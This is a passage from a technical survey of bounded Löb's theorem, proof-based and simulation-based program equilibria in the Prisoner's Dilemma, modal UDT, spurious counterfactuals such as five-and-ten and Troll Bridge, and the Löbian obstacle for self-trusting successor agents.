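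### Löb's theorem with a budget

Let S be the proof system and p(k) a statement about the number k. Critch's theorem is that, for any computable function f that grows fast enough,

if S ⊢ for all k, □⟨f(k)⟩p(k) → p(k), then for some threshold k̂, S ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

When p(k) is ⊥, the assumption would require S to prove its own consistency, so the counterexample disappears.

S has to represent every computable function, write a number k in about log k symbols (in binary, for instance), and allow abbreviations. The derivability conditions now come with costs:

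- Proofs of A → B and of A, with a and b symbols, combine into a proof of B with a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant.
- A proof of "for all k, A(k)" with N symbols yields, for each k, a proof of A(k) with about 2N + log k symbols.
- If A has a proof of n symbols, then □⟨n⟩A has a proof of at most E(n) symbols, and S can prove this about itself.

The function E measures how much longer a proof becomes when S verifies it internally. "Fast enough" means that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds every multiple of E(c log k). Critch expects E to be roughly linear in practical systems, since checking a line of a proof mostly involves comparing strings.

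The proof follows Löb's and keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k).

1. A diagonal lemma with a parameter gives a formula ψ(k) such that S ⊢ for all k, ψ(k) ↔ (□⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Then □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) symbols. Combining the two with the equivalence in step 1, which costs about log k symbols for each k, gives a proof of p(k). For large k its total length is below f(k).
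3. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) → □⟨f(k)⟩p(k) for all large k. By the assumption, it also proves □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) → p(k).
4. By the equivalence in step 1, this last implication is ψ(k). So S proves, in one proof of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k.
5. Each instance ψ(k) therefore has a proof of about log k symbols, which is fewer than g(k). S can prove this too, so it proves □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k), and step 3 gives p(k).

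For the bounded FairBots, let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates. S can prove this from the code for all k at once, so the assumption holds with f(k) = k. Two copies therefore cooperate for every k above some threshold. The infinite regress does not exhaust the search limit, because the length of the proof they need grows only like log k. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them at first either predicted that both searches would reach the limit without finding a proof, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

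The agents need not have the same code or the same budget, but very unequal budgets cause a problem. A sentence about FairBotₘ has to mention m, which takes about log m symbols, and an agent with a smaller budget than that cannot write down the statement it has to prove. Critch therefore adds an allowance to each agent's budget that grows with the length of its opponent's code. Any two agents that cooperate when they find a proof within this larger budget will cooperate with each other, once both of their parameters are large enough. If E is linear, an allowance of a little over 6ℓ² symbols is enough for an opponent whose code has length ℓ. For 10,000 characters of code, that is about 600 million extra symbols. The journal version of the theorem appeared in 2019.

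### What the programs do by default

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and pair it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". They are now commonly called DupocBot and CupodBot. If the proof system is sound, DupocBot is never exploited, and CupodBot never exploits its opponent because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects.

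The limit k on proof length, in characters, can determine the outcome of a match. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot because ten characters are too few to write down a proof that DefectBot defects. With k = 10⁹, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. Against its own copy, CupodBot cooperates when k is tiny, for the same reason. When k is large, the bounded Löb theorem applies to the statement "CupodBot defects against its copy", and both defect. Two CupodBots therefore score 2 each when k is tiny and 0 each when k is large, while two DupocBots score 0 each when k is tiny and 2 each when it is large.

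Critch and colleagues also define programs that search for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. DIMCID defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues list ten open problems, including the matches of DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID. Another is to find a version of PrudentBot with a limited budget. They were unsure whether bounded versions of all the modal agents could be built with existing logic.

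### Settling matches in a fixed proof system

Critch and colleagues listed efficiency assumptions that a proof system should satisfy, including that E is linear, but left the choice of system open. Duclaux and colleagues use a specific system, S, which is Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, that stand for the two actions. One extra axiom states that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

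For this system they prove that E is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is weaker than the linear one Critch and colleagues assumed, but it is enough because the Löb argument only needs S to verify proofs whose length is a power of log k, and a polynomial in log k eventually falls below k.

The two action constants play the same role in S, and this determines the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot. Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout any proof in S gives another proof with the same number of symbols. Exchanging the actions in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CupodBot.

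1. Suppose DupocBot plays a against CupodBot, and CupodBot plays b.
2. Exchange the two actions everywhere. DupocBot becomes CupodBot and the reverse, and every search succeeds or fails as before. So CupodBot plays the opposite of a against DupocBot.
3. Therefore b is the opposite of a, and the outcome is either (C, D) or (D, C).
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, which rules out (C, D).

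DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k. Step 2 has a technical difficulty because a sentence of S can refer to a program only through its code number, and exchanging the constants leaves an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues get around this by naming each program with a term that contains the constants, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. The theorem is about S, and in a system where one action took more symbols to write than the other, the exchange could change a proof's length and this argument would fail.

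The modal versions of the two programs have the same outcome. FairBot plays C at world 0 and D from world 1 on, while its counterpart does the opposite.

DIMCID has a flaw that makes it defect against every opponent for all large k, just as DefectBot does. Duclaux and colleagues refute an example given by Critch and colleagues, in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q "its opponent defects". DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q, so p ↔ □⟨k⟩(p ∨ q). A proof of p needs only a short extra step to become a proof of p ∨ q, so a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it therefore does defect. The conditional ¬p → q is true only because its condition, "if I cooperate", is false. Because DIMCID always defects for large k, its match with DupocBot is also settled, and both defect.

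Duclaux and colleagues checked all of these results in the proof assistant Lean 4. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them for the bound on E, and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of it over about two months, while the authors designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. The proofs' validity does not depend on who wrote them, because Lean's small checking program verifies every step and the project adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. Lean does not check whether the definitions capture what people mean by a program, a proof length or a search. To judge that, a reader has to examine ten definitions and trust the *Foundation* library they build on.

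### The cost of certifying a failed search

In the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, each program searches for a proof of a true sentence and does not find one. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot does cooperate, but only because its own search fails, so proving that it cooperates requires proving that the sentence it was looking for has no proof of at most k symbols. S can always prove this by checking the candidate proofs, but the resulting proof may be longer than k symbols.

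When a search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, S may have no proof of that failure within the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose there is such a proof. S is sound, so AntiBot defects. But AntiBot finds the proof and cooperates, which is a contradiction.
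2. So there is no such proof, the search fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. If S could certify every failed search within its budget, it would have a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects. Step 2 has ruled this out.

The sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" is true and provable, but every proof of it has more than k symbols. Logicians use the same construction to study how long proofs of consistency must be. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes their sentence as a bounded counterpart of Gödel's sentence, equivalent to "I have no proof of length at most m".

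Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a consistent theory needs at least n^ε symbols to prove its own Con(n), for some ε > 0. He also asked whether a polynomial number is enough, and it is. For proof systems that allow naming an object once it is proved to exist, the lower bound rises to about n/log² n. These bounds sharpen Gödel's second theorem. If a theory could prove its consistency outright, substituting n into that proof would prove Con(n) in about log n symbols, fewer than the lower bounds allow.

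These results leave open whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, and several matches depend on the answer. One involves CupodTrollBot, which defects if it proves that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's and cooperates otherwise. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove, within k symbols, that a search of length k fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if such a proof exists, S can prove Con(n), for n slightly below k, in slightly more than k symbols. So if no such short proofs of consistency exist, DupocBot defects. If they do exist, DupocBot's proof might still be longer than k symbols.

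The undecided matches include the ones for which PrudentBot was designed. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which for a FairBot means proving that a search fails. The modal PrudentBot does this in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues build a bounded version that runs both of its searches with the same budget k as its opponent, and its outcomes for large k depend on whether the certificates fit:

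| Match | If they do not fit | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against its copy | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| PrudentBot against DupocBot | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| PrudentBot against CupodBot | (D, C) | (D, D) |
| DupocBot against CupodTrollBot | (D, C) | (C, C) |

The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC involves two such questions. If CIMCIC can prove that its cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. If it cannot, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds its proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes, so Duclaux and colleagues have reduced the problem but not solved it. They settle 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

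A designer can avoid part of the difficulty by giving PrudentBot a larger budget for its check than its opponent has for its search. Proofs of Con(n) have length polynomial in n, so a polynomially larger budget should be enough to certify that a FairBot's search fails. This works only against opponents that have smaller budgets and, probably, reason in a theory no stronger than PrudentBot's own. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) report in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that Pudlák has conjectured that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for T plus the statement that T is consistent. If so, a PrudentBot reasoning in PA could not certify the failed searches of a FairBot that uses PA+1 with only a polynomially larger budget. Nobody is likely to prove a conjecture of this kind soon, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, as Pudlák points out.

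### How large the budget has to be

The bounded Löb theorem guarantees that a threshold k̂ exists but gives no value for it. The degree-16 bound on E suggests how large a threshold taken directly from the proof could be. If we ignore all constants, (log k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far smaller, because the bound on E may be much larger than necessary.

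Suppose S has a proof of □P → P with at most k symbols. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Levine poses the open problem of finding the smallest function F such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of P. According to Levine, the argument now shows only that a proof exists, and a polynomial bound with explicit constants would also give a limit on proof length that is enough for the agent's search.

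In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, the step that adds the most length converts a proof of the self-referential sentence B into a proof that B is provable. F should therefore depend mainly on how much length it takes to verify a proof inside the system. Pudlák treats it as known that this length is polynomial, which suggests that the hard part is finding the constants.

Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBotₖ, and says that Critch's theorem still needs "internal domination" for the chosen system and coding. Critch assumes that f eventually outgrows E(c log k), but steps 2 and 3 of his proof use inequalities of this kind inside S, so S must also be able to prove them. Once this is established, Levine proposes using a "repaired cooperation argument" to calculate k̂. Lean has checked the theorem for f(k) = k in the system of Duclaux and colleagues, so a threshold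 is known to exist there, but its size is still unknown.

As a first experiment, Levine suggests programming a bounded proof search in a weak system for two specific agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would show whether this k grows polynomially with the length of their code.

### Running the opponent instead

An agent can simulate its opponent instead of searching for proofs, provided that the chain of programs simulating each other eventually ends. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed ending it at random. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the resulting move. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain that two such programs always cooperate because the chain of simulations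 ends with probability 1, the last program in it cooperates, and each of the others copies that move.

With the payoffs used so far, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability q against the ε-grounded FairBot therefore averages

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

The opponent's expected payoff increases with q, its probability of cooperating, as long as ε is below two thirds, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. DefectBot averages 3ε. If ε is 0.01, DefectBot averages 0.03 and the ε-grounded FairBot loses an average of 0.01. At the same ε, a match between two ε-grounded FairBots takes 99 nested simulations on average. A smaller ε reduces what defectors gain but makes the chains of simulations longer.

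Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation mainly because it works on programs that are hard to understand. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run the network. Unlike CliqueBot and DupocBot, the ε-grounded FairBot also treats two programs the same way if they behave the same way towards it. For large k, DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against CupodBot, although both cooperate with DupocBot.

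DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, whatever its limit on proof length, as long as its proof system is sound. It also halts against every opponent, because it never runs the opponent's program. A simulator can get stuck on a program designed to run forever, so Cooper and colleagues have to restrict which programs players may submit. Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that a prover can do better than simulation if it first tries the hypotheses that would end the loop of mutual reasoning. The Löb argument supports their claim to the extent that the proof needs only about log k symbols, but finding a proof of that length by blind search may still be infeasible.

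Simulation works less well with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and when ε is below one half the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, can leave a program unable to tell whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 can take points from either of the other two. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may have been punishing player 3 for a defection further down the chain of simulations.

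Cooper and colleagues let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates every player in each earlier round, giving them the sequence with its first entries removed. The simulations cannot go deeper than the count, so the process ends. With shared randomness, such programs can sustain every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the others can force it down to. Without shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, and it is not known exactly which outcomes they can achieve.

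Agents that use different methods can also cooperate. Suppose FairBotₖ plays an ε-grounded FairBot and searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate whatever random draws it makes. If FairBotₖ finds one, it cooperates, so any simulation of it returns C, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whatever its draws. S can prove this for all k together, so by the bounded Löb theorem the two cooperate once k is large enough. But simulating FairBotₖ requires running its entire proof search, which nobody can do in practice.

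Duclaux and colleagues put both kinds of program into one population and let those that earned more than average spread. Their library contains DupocBot, CupodBot, the two constant programs and four simulators. One simulator, TitForTatBot, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. All 1,000 random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation, usually with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot surviving together. Two pairings in the library depend on the unsolved question about consistency proofs, and this result assumes that the certificates do not fit. If they do fit, 959 mixtures reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the runs stopped. Among the survivors, CooperateBot can be exploited by DefectBot, and TitForTatBot by OBot, a simulator that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.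 In a population of DupocBots, no program in the library earns more than DupocBot.

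## Letting an agent choose its action by what it can prove

FairBot and PrudentBot are fixed strategies for one game. A more general agent would work out what to do from a description of its situation. In 2011 Slepnev described such an agent as a logical version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed two years earlier. Dai's agent chooses a policy (a rule for what to do after each possible observation) by comparing expected payoffs conditional on "this algorithm follows that policy". Slepnev's agent instead looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get that payoff".

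The version in GL is called modal UDT. We number the actions from 1 to m and the outcomes from 1 to n, with the best outcome first. Aᵢ is the sentence "the agent takes action i", and Uⱼ is "outcome j occurs".

1. Start with the best outcome. For each action in turn, ask whether PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and take the first action for which it does.
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next best outcome, and so on down the list.
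3. If every search fails, take action 1.

The formula for Aᵢ is true exactly when some □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true and every box that comes earlier in the search is false. The agent also takes action 1 when all the boxes are false. Every letter in these formulas is inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees a unique result. The formulas for the situation may mention the agent's action outside a box, because the environment can run the agent.

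Newcomb's problem illustrates the procedure. A program puts 1,000 dollars in one box. It then runs the agent and puts a million in a second box only if the agent takes that box alone. The highest conceivable payoff is 1,001,000 dollars, but the program never pays it. If PA proved that some action led to this payoff, the agent would take that action and PA would have proved something false. So the agent finds no such proof and tries 1,000,000 dollars next. The statement "if I take only the second box, I get a million" follows directly from the program's code, so the agent takes only the second box.

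### The five-and-ten problem

An agent of this kind can fail at a much easier choice. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent that takes each action in turn, tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order, and stores the first one that PA proves would follow. It then chooses the action with the highest stored payoff. The search cannot run forever because the agent uses a device that answers whether PA proves a given sentence.

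Suppose the agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let F be "the agent takes the five" and T be "the agent takes the ten". The agent tries the payoff 5 first when it evaluates the five, and 0 first when it evaluates the ten.

1. PA proves "if F, the payoff is 5" from the code, so the agent stores 5 for the five.
2. Suppose PA proves F. The agent takes only one bill, so PA also proves ¬T.
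3. An implication with a false condition is true whatever its conclusion. PA therefore proves "if T, the payoff is 0".
4. The agent tries 0 first for the ten, so it stores 0.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
6. PA can carry out steps 2 to 5 itself, so it proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem it proves F, and the agent does take the five.

The agent's behaviour reduces to F ↔ □F, the same equation that makes two FairBots cooperate. The derivation contains no false statements. The theorem "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true because the agent does not take the ten. Such an implication is called a spurious counterfactual, and its proof is called a spurious proof.

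According to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Benja Fallenstein first noticed the problem. Slepnev's example is an agent that accepts a proof as input, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof that leads it to take the worse action, so checking proofs for errors does not protect it. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version in which the agent reasons that, because it maximises money, the five would have to be worth more if it chose the five.

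### Two repairs

Vladimir Nesov proposed adding a clause, called the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe", that runs before the main search. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. If PA is sound, it cannot prove ¬T, because the agent would then take the ten and the theorem would be false. So step 3 never has the false condition it relies on, and the only payoff PA can prove for taking the ten is 10.

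The rule works by keeping PA from proving what the agent will do. If the agent checks the five before the ten, it takes the five at world 0 and the ten at every later world, so PA+1 can prove that it takes the ten but PA cannot. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory that an agent would sabotage its self-knowledge, and says it is unclear whether an agent that can edit its code would keep the clause.

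The other repair changes the order of the search. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent stores for each action either the true payoff or the first payoff it tried, because if there is a spurious proof of one payoff, there are spurious proofs of all of them. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when that action's true payoff and first-tried payoff are both higher than the better action's first-tried payoff. In the example, the five's true payoff and first-tried payoff are both 5, and the ten's first-tried payoff is 0, so the agent takes the five. If both searches had started at 0, the agent's tie-breaking rule would have decided which bill it took.

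Starting every search at the highest possible payoff removes the problem. A spurious proof about the ten would then make the agent record the highest payoff for the ten and choose it, even though PA had proved that it would not. This cannot happen, because PA is sound. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for an agent that knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs, no other search order guarantees the best action. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the action, that PA can prove each action's true payoff, and that the search order is simple enough for PA to reason about. Benson-Tilsen treats the descending search as a form of the chicken rule, since it also makes the agent contradict any proof that it will avoid an action.

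Modal UDT searches from the best outcome downwards, so it takes the ten without a separate clause.

### When the procedure finds the best action

Fallenstein, working with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares, proved that modal UDT does as well as any agent can on a certain class of problems, provided it reasons in a strong enough theory. The class consists of problems in which the outcome provably depends only on the action. Formally, a decision problem is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), one for each outcome, where a is a list of sentences stating which action the agent takes. GL must prove that exactly one of the outcomes occurs. The problem is provably extensional if

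GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where ↔ between two lists means that their corresponding entries are equivalent. This always holds if the sentences about the agent's action never appear inside a box.

By the theorem, for every provably extensional problem there is a true formula φ, with no propositional letters, such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA+φ. As before, PA must be sound. The proof takes φ to be the complete list of each action's outcome.

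1. If the agent takes action i, extensionality gives it the same outcome as an agent that always takes i, and φ states what that outcome is. So PA+φ proves the true implication for every action.
2. The search therefore finds a proof for the best achievable outcome, unless it finds a proof for something better first.
3. If it did, the agent would take the action in question. Since PA+φ is sound, it would receive an outcome better than the best achievable one, which is impossible.

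*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a general axiom is enough, which avoids the apparent cheating of putting the answer among the axioms. Each GL formula without letters is decided by assuming ¬□ⁿ⊥ for large enough n, so the agent can use PA+n and needs to know only how large n must be for the particular problem. According to the same post, Fallenstein checked that the result also holds for a version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

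Extensionality excludes most of the matches in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the opponent's move there depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Modal UDT never reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot. If it did, PA would prove that it cooperates, and so would also prove "if I defect, I get 3", which would be vacuously true. The agent looks for 3 before it looks for 2, so it would find this proof and defect. The outcome is in fact worse than mutual defection. If modal UDT searches in PA and tries defection first, the match goes as follows:

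| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT | D | D | C | C |
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| Modal UDT's payoff | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

From world 3 on, the only implication still provable is that cooperating yields −1, so the agent cooperates and gets −1. It also gets −1 if it tries cooperation first. Against FairBot, CooperateBot would have received 2 and DefectBot 0.

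Modal UDT's later searches cannot assume that the theory used in the earlier ones is consistent. An "escalating" version addresses this weakness by using a stronger theory for each successive search. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports that an agent that always takes the same action can still outperform this version in environments that use a strong theory to predict it.

### Evil problems

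The theorem fixes the problem first and then chooses the theory. No single agent can do best on every provably extensional problem, as a LessWrong user called drnickbone argued informally and Fallenstein proved in GL. Take any modal decision theory T, meaning a list of formulas that selects exactly one action and has every letter inside a box. Suppose there are at least two actions and two outcomes. The "evil" problem for T works like this:

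1. It works out what T would do when facing this very problem. The fixed-point theorem guarantees an answer.
2. It compares that action with the one the actual agent takes.
3. If they match, the agent gets the second-best outcome. Otherwise it gets the best.

T always matches itself, so it gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best. The problem is still provably extensional because T's action is a fixed fact about the problem, and the actual agent's action appears only outside boxes.

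With two actions, modal UDT searching for proofs in PA takes action 1 on its own evil problem, and PA+2 can prove this. Modal UDT searching in PA+2 therefore proves that action 2 yields the best outcome, and takes it. But the PA+2 version has its own evil problem, as does every stronger version. Randomising doesn't help either, because with N options the problem can reward whichever one T is least likely to choose, so T wins with probability at most 1/N.

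One can argue that losing this way is not a sign of bad reasoning, because the winner has to know what T does, which takes more computation than T itself performs, and T would do just as well if someone told it the answer. This argument seems right for evil problems, where T fails only because it lacks a fact, but it is less convincing for an agent that is certain of something false.

### Troll Bridge

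Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a problem due to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge guarded by a troll or stay where it is. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the purely logical version means crossing when PA is inconsistent. Let X be "the agent crosses".

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
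| The agent stays | 0 | 0 |

Assume the agent crosses if PA proves "if X, the payoff is 10" and stays otherwise. Modal UDT does the same if it considers crossing first. Let L be the sentence "if X, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves L, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA then proves that crossing pays both 10 and −10, so it proves ¬X.
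3. PA can also verify the proof that made the agent cross, so it proves X.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. The payoff is −10.
5. This argument goes through inside PA, so PA proves □L → L. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.
6. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing pays 10, so the agent stays and gets 0.

The bridge was safe, because PA is consistent and crossing would have paid 10. (Demski's own write-up applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is invalid in general, and the steps above avoid it by closing both assumptions first.)

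An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. Demski does not object to its refusal to cross, but he does object to its certainty that the bridge would have exploded. The agent also reasons as though it could make PA inconsistent by crossing.

Troll Bridge is provably extensional, so Fallenstein's theorem applies to it. When modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+1, it has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that crossing yields a utility of 10, and it crosses. But if the troll tests the consistency of PA+1 instead of PA, the agent again refuses to cross.

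A commenter objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. Demski replied that it works whichever action the agent tries first, but evaluating the problem world by world shows that the order matters. If modal UDT tries staying first, it stays at world 0, crosses at every later world, and gets 10. In this order, the assumptions of step 1 imply only that PA proves its own inconsistency, □□⊥, whereas the troll acts on □⊥. Demski's other reply, that one can change the troll's rule to suit the agent, is stronger. A troll that acts on □□⊥ makes this version refuse to cross as well. It would also be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on the order in which it listed its actions.

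### The same bridge with probabilities

Demski shows that an agent can use probabilities and still refuse to cross, although weighing the risks might seem to favour crossing. For example, if the agent gave the explosion a probability of 1 per cent, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 on average.

This agent's probabilities are coherent, so it is certain of everything its logic proves. It evaluates each action by the expected payoff conditional on taking it. That expectation is undefined when the action has probability 0, so the agent needs its own version of the chicken rule. It crosses if P(X) = 0, stays if P(¬X) = 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, staying if the two expectations are equal. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because P(X) = 0. Let L again be "if X, the payoff is −10".

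1. Suppose the agent's logic proves L, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. L has probability 1. If P(X) is above 0, the expected payoff conditional on crossing is −10, which is less than the 0 for staying, so the agent would have stayed.
3. The agent must therefore have crossed because P(X) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So the logic proves □L → L, and by Löb's theorem it proves L.
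5. The agent is now certain that crossing pays −10, and it stays.

The agent never weighs the risk, because the proof fixes the conditional expectation. It would refuse to cross for a gain of 10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 instead of 10, whatever probability it gives to its logic being inconsistent.

One objection is that a real agent won't have worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. Demski answers that the agent only has to accept the proofs it finds, and to find this one eventually. When a commenter pointed out that Löb's theorem is about provability and not about what a limited search finds, Demski referred to Critch's bounded version of the theorem but did not work out the details.

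Practice does not necessarily help either. Suppose the agent sometimes crosses at random to see what happens, and the troll counts this as a bad reason too. Demski claims, again without giving the proof, that an agent based on a logical inductor, which keeps revising its probabilities, could cross safely many times and then stop for good once it found the argument. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related failure without a troll. A logical inductor's probabilities come from a market of betting strategies, and a wealthy strategy can bet that some action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the bet never loses money and the strategy can repeat it. The usual remedy is random exploration, which serves the same purpose as the chicken rule.

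### Is refusing a mistake?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* think the agent is right not to cross. One commenter has the agent reason that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good, which would amount to proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the bridge would blow up. This is a good defence of an agent that acts only on proofs, and Demski largely accepts it. It does not apply to the agent with probabilities, which could have crossed as a calculated risk and has no reason besides the circular argument to expect disaster.

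Demski compares the mistake to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. Someone watching a stranger play might reasonably draw this conclusion, but the player should not, because the player is still choosing and has already seen the checkmate.

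Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the same diagnosis of the original problem, in which the payoffs are 10, 0 and 5. The proof search causes the action, but the argument runs backwards, from the assumed action to the conclusion that the search must have succeeded. When the causes are physical, a standard way to prevent this inference is to evaluate an action after cutting its links to its causes and keeping only the links to its effects. Eisenstat points out that logic has no good equivalent yet.

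Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length could distinguish genuine consequences of an action from spurious ones. "If I cross, I get −10" would count as a genuine consequence of crossing if its proof was much shorter than any proof of the opposite. Eisenstat designed the problem to refute this. When the agent searches only proofs of length up to n, the spurious implication has a proof whose length grows like log n. Any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and crossed. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a modified measure, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

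Another suggestion is that the agent should stop thinking when further thought would harm it. Demski replies that the harmful proof is short, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss it would also stop before its other beliefs were very useful.

Demski prefers agents that learn from experience what their actions lead to. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would expect 10 from crossing the next one, even if it could prove that crossing yields −10. Its expectations would have to be accurate only for the actions it takes. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes disregard a valid proof about its own action, and a commenter doubted that one could trust such an agent in other situations. Demski accepts this drawback because an agent whose expectations follow every provable implication will not cross the troll's bridge.

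## Deciding whether to trust a successor's proofs

An agent that acts only when it has proved an action safe may want to write a faster program that follows the same rule. It cannot check the new program's actions one by one, because a program worth building will find actions the agent has not thought of. The agent has to approve those actions in advance, knowing only the rule that selects them. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) uses its title as the name for this kind of reasoning, in which an agent tries to reach reliable conclusions about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting characters cleverer than their author. The wiki entry *tiling agents* describes the first agent in a sequence as "tiling itself" if each agent can build the next.

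### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent that has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may propose another action, along with a proof in some theory T that the proposal is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

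The agent needs to reach the same conclusion about a successor with the same design. Let T′ be the successor's theory, and write □′ for "T′ proves". For any action b, let G(b) be the sentence "b is at least as good as the successor's default".

1. From the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor takes b only if b is the default or T′ proves G(b).
2. The default is as good as itself, so only the second case needs an argument.
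3. In that case the agent needs T ⊢ □′G(b) → G(b), for every b that the successor might take.
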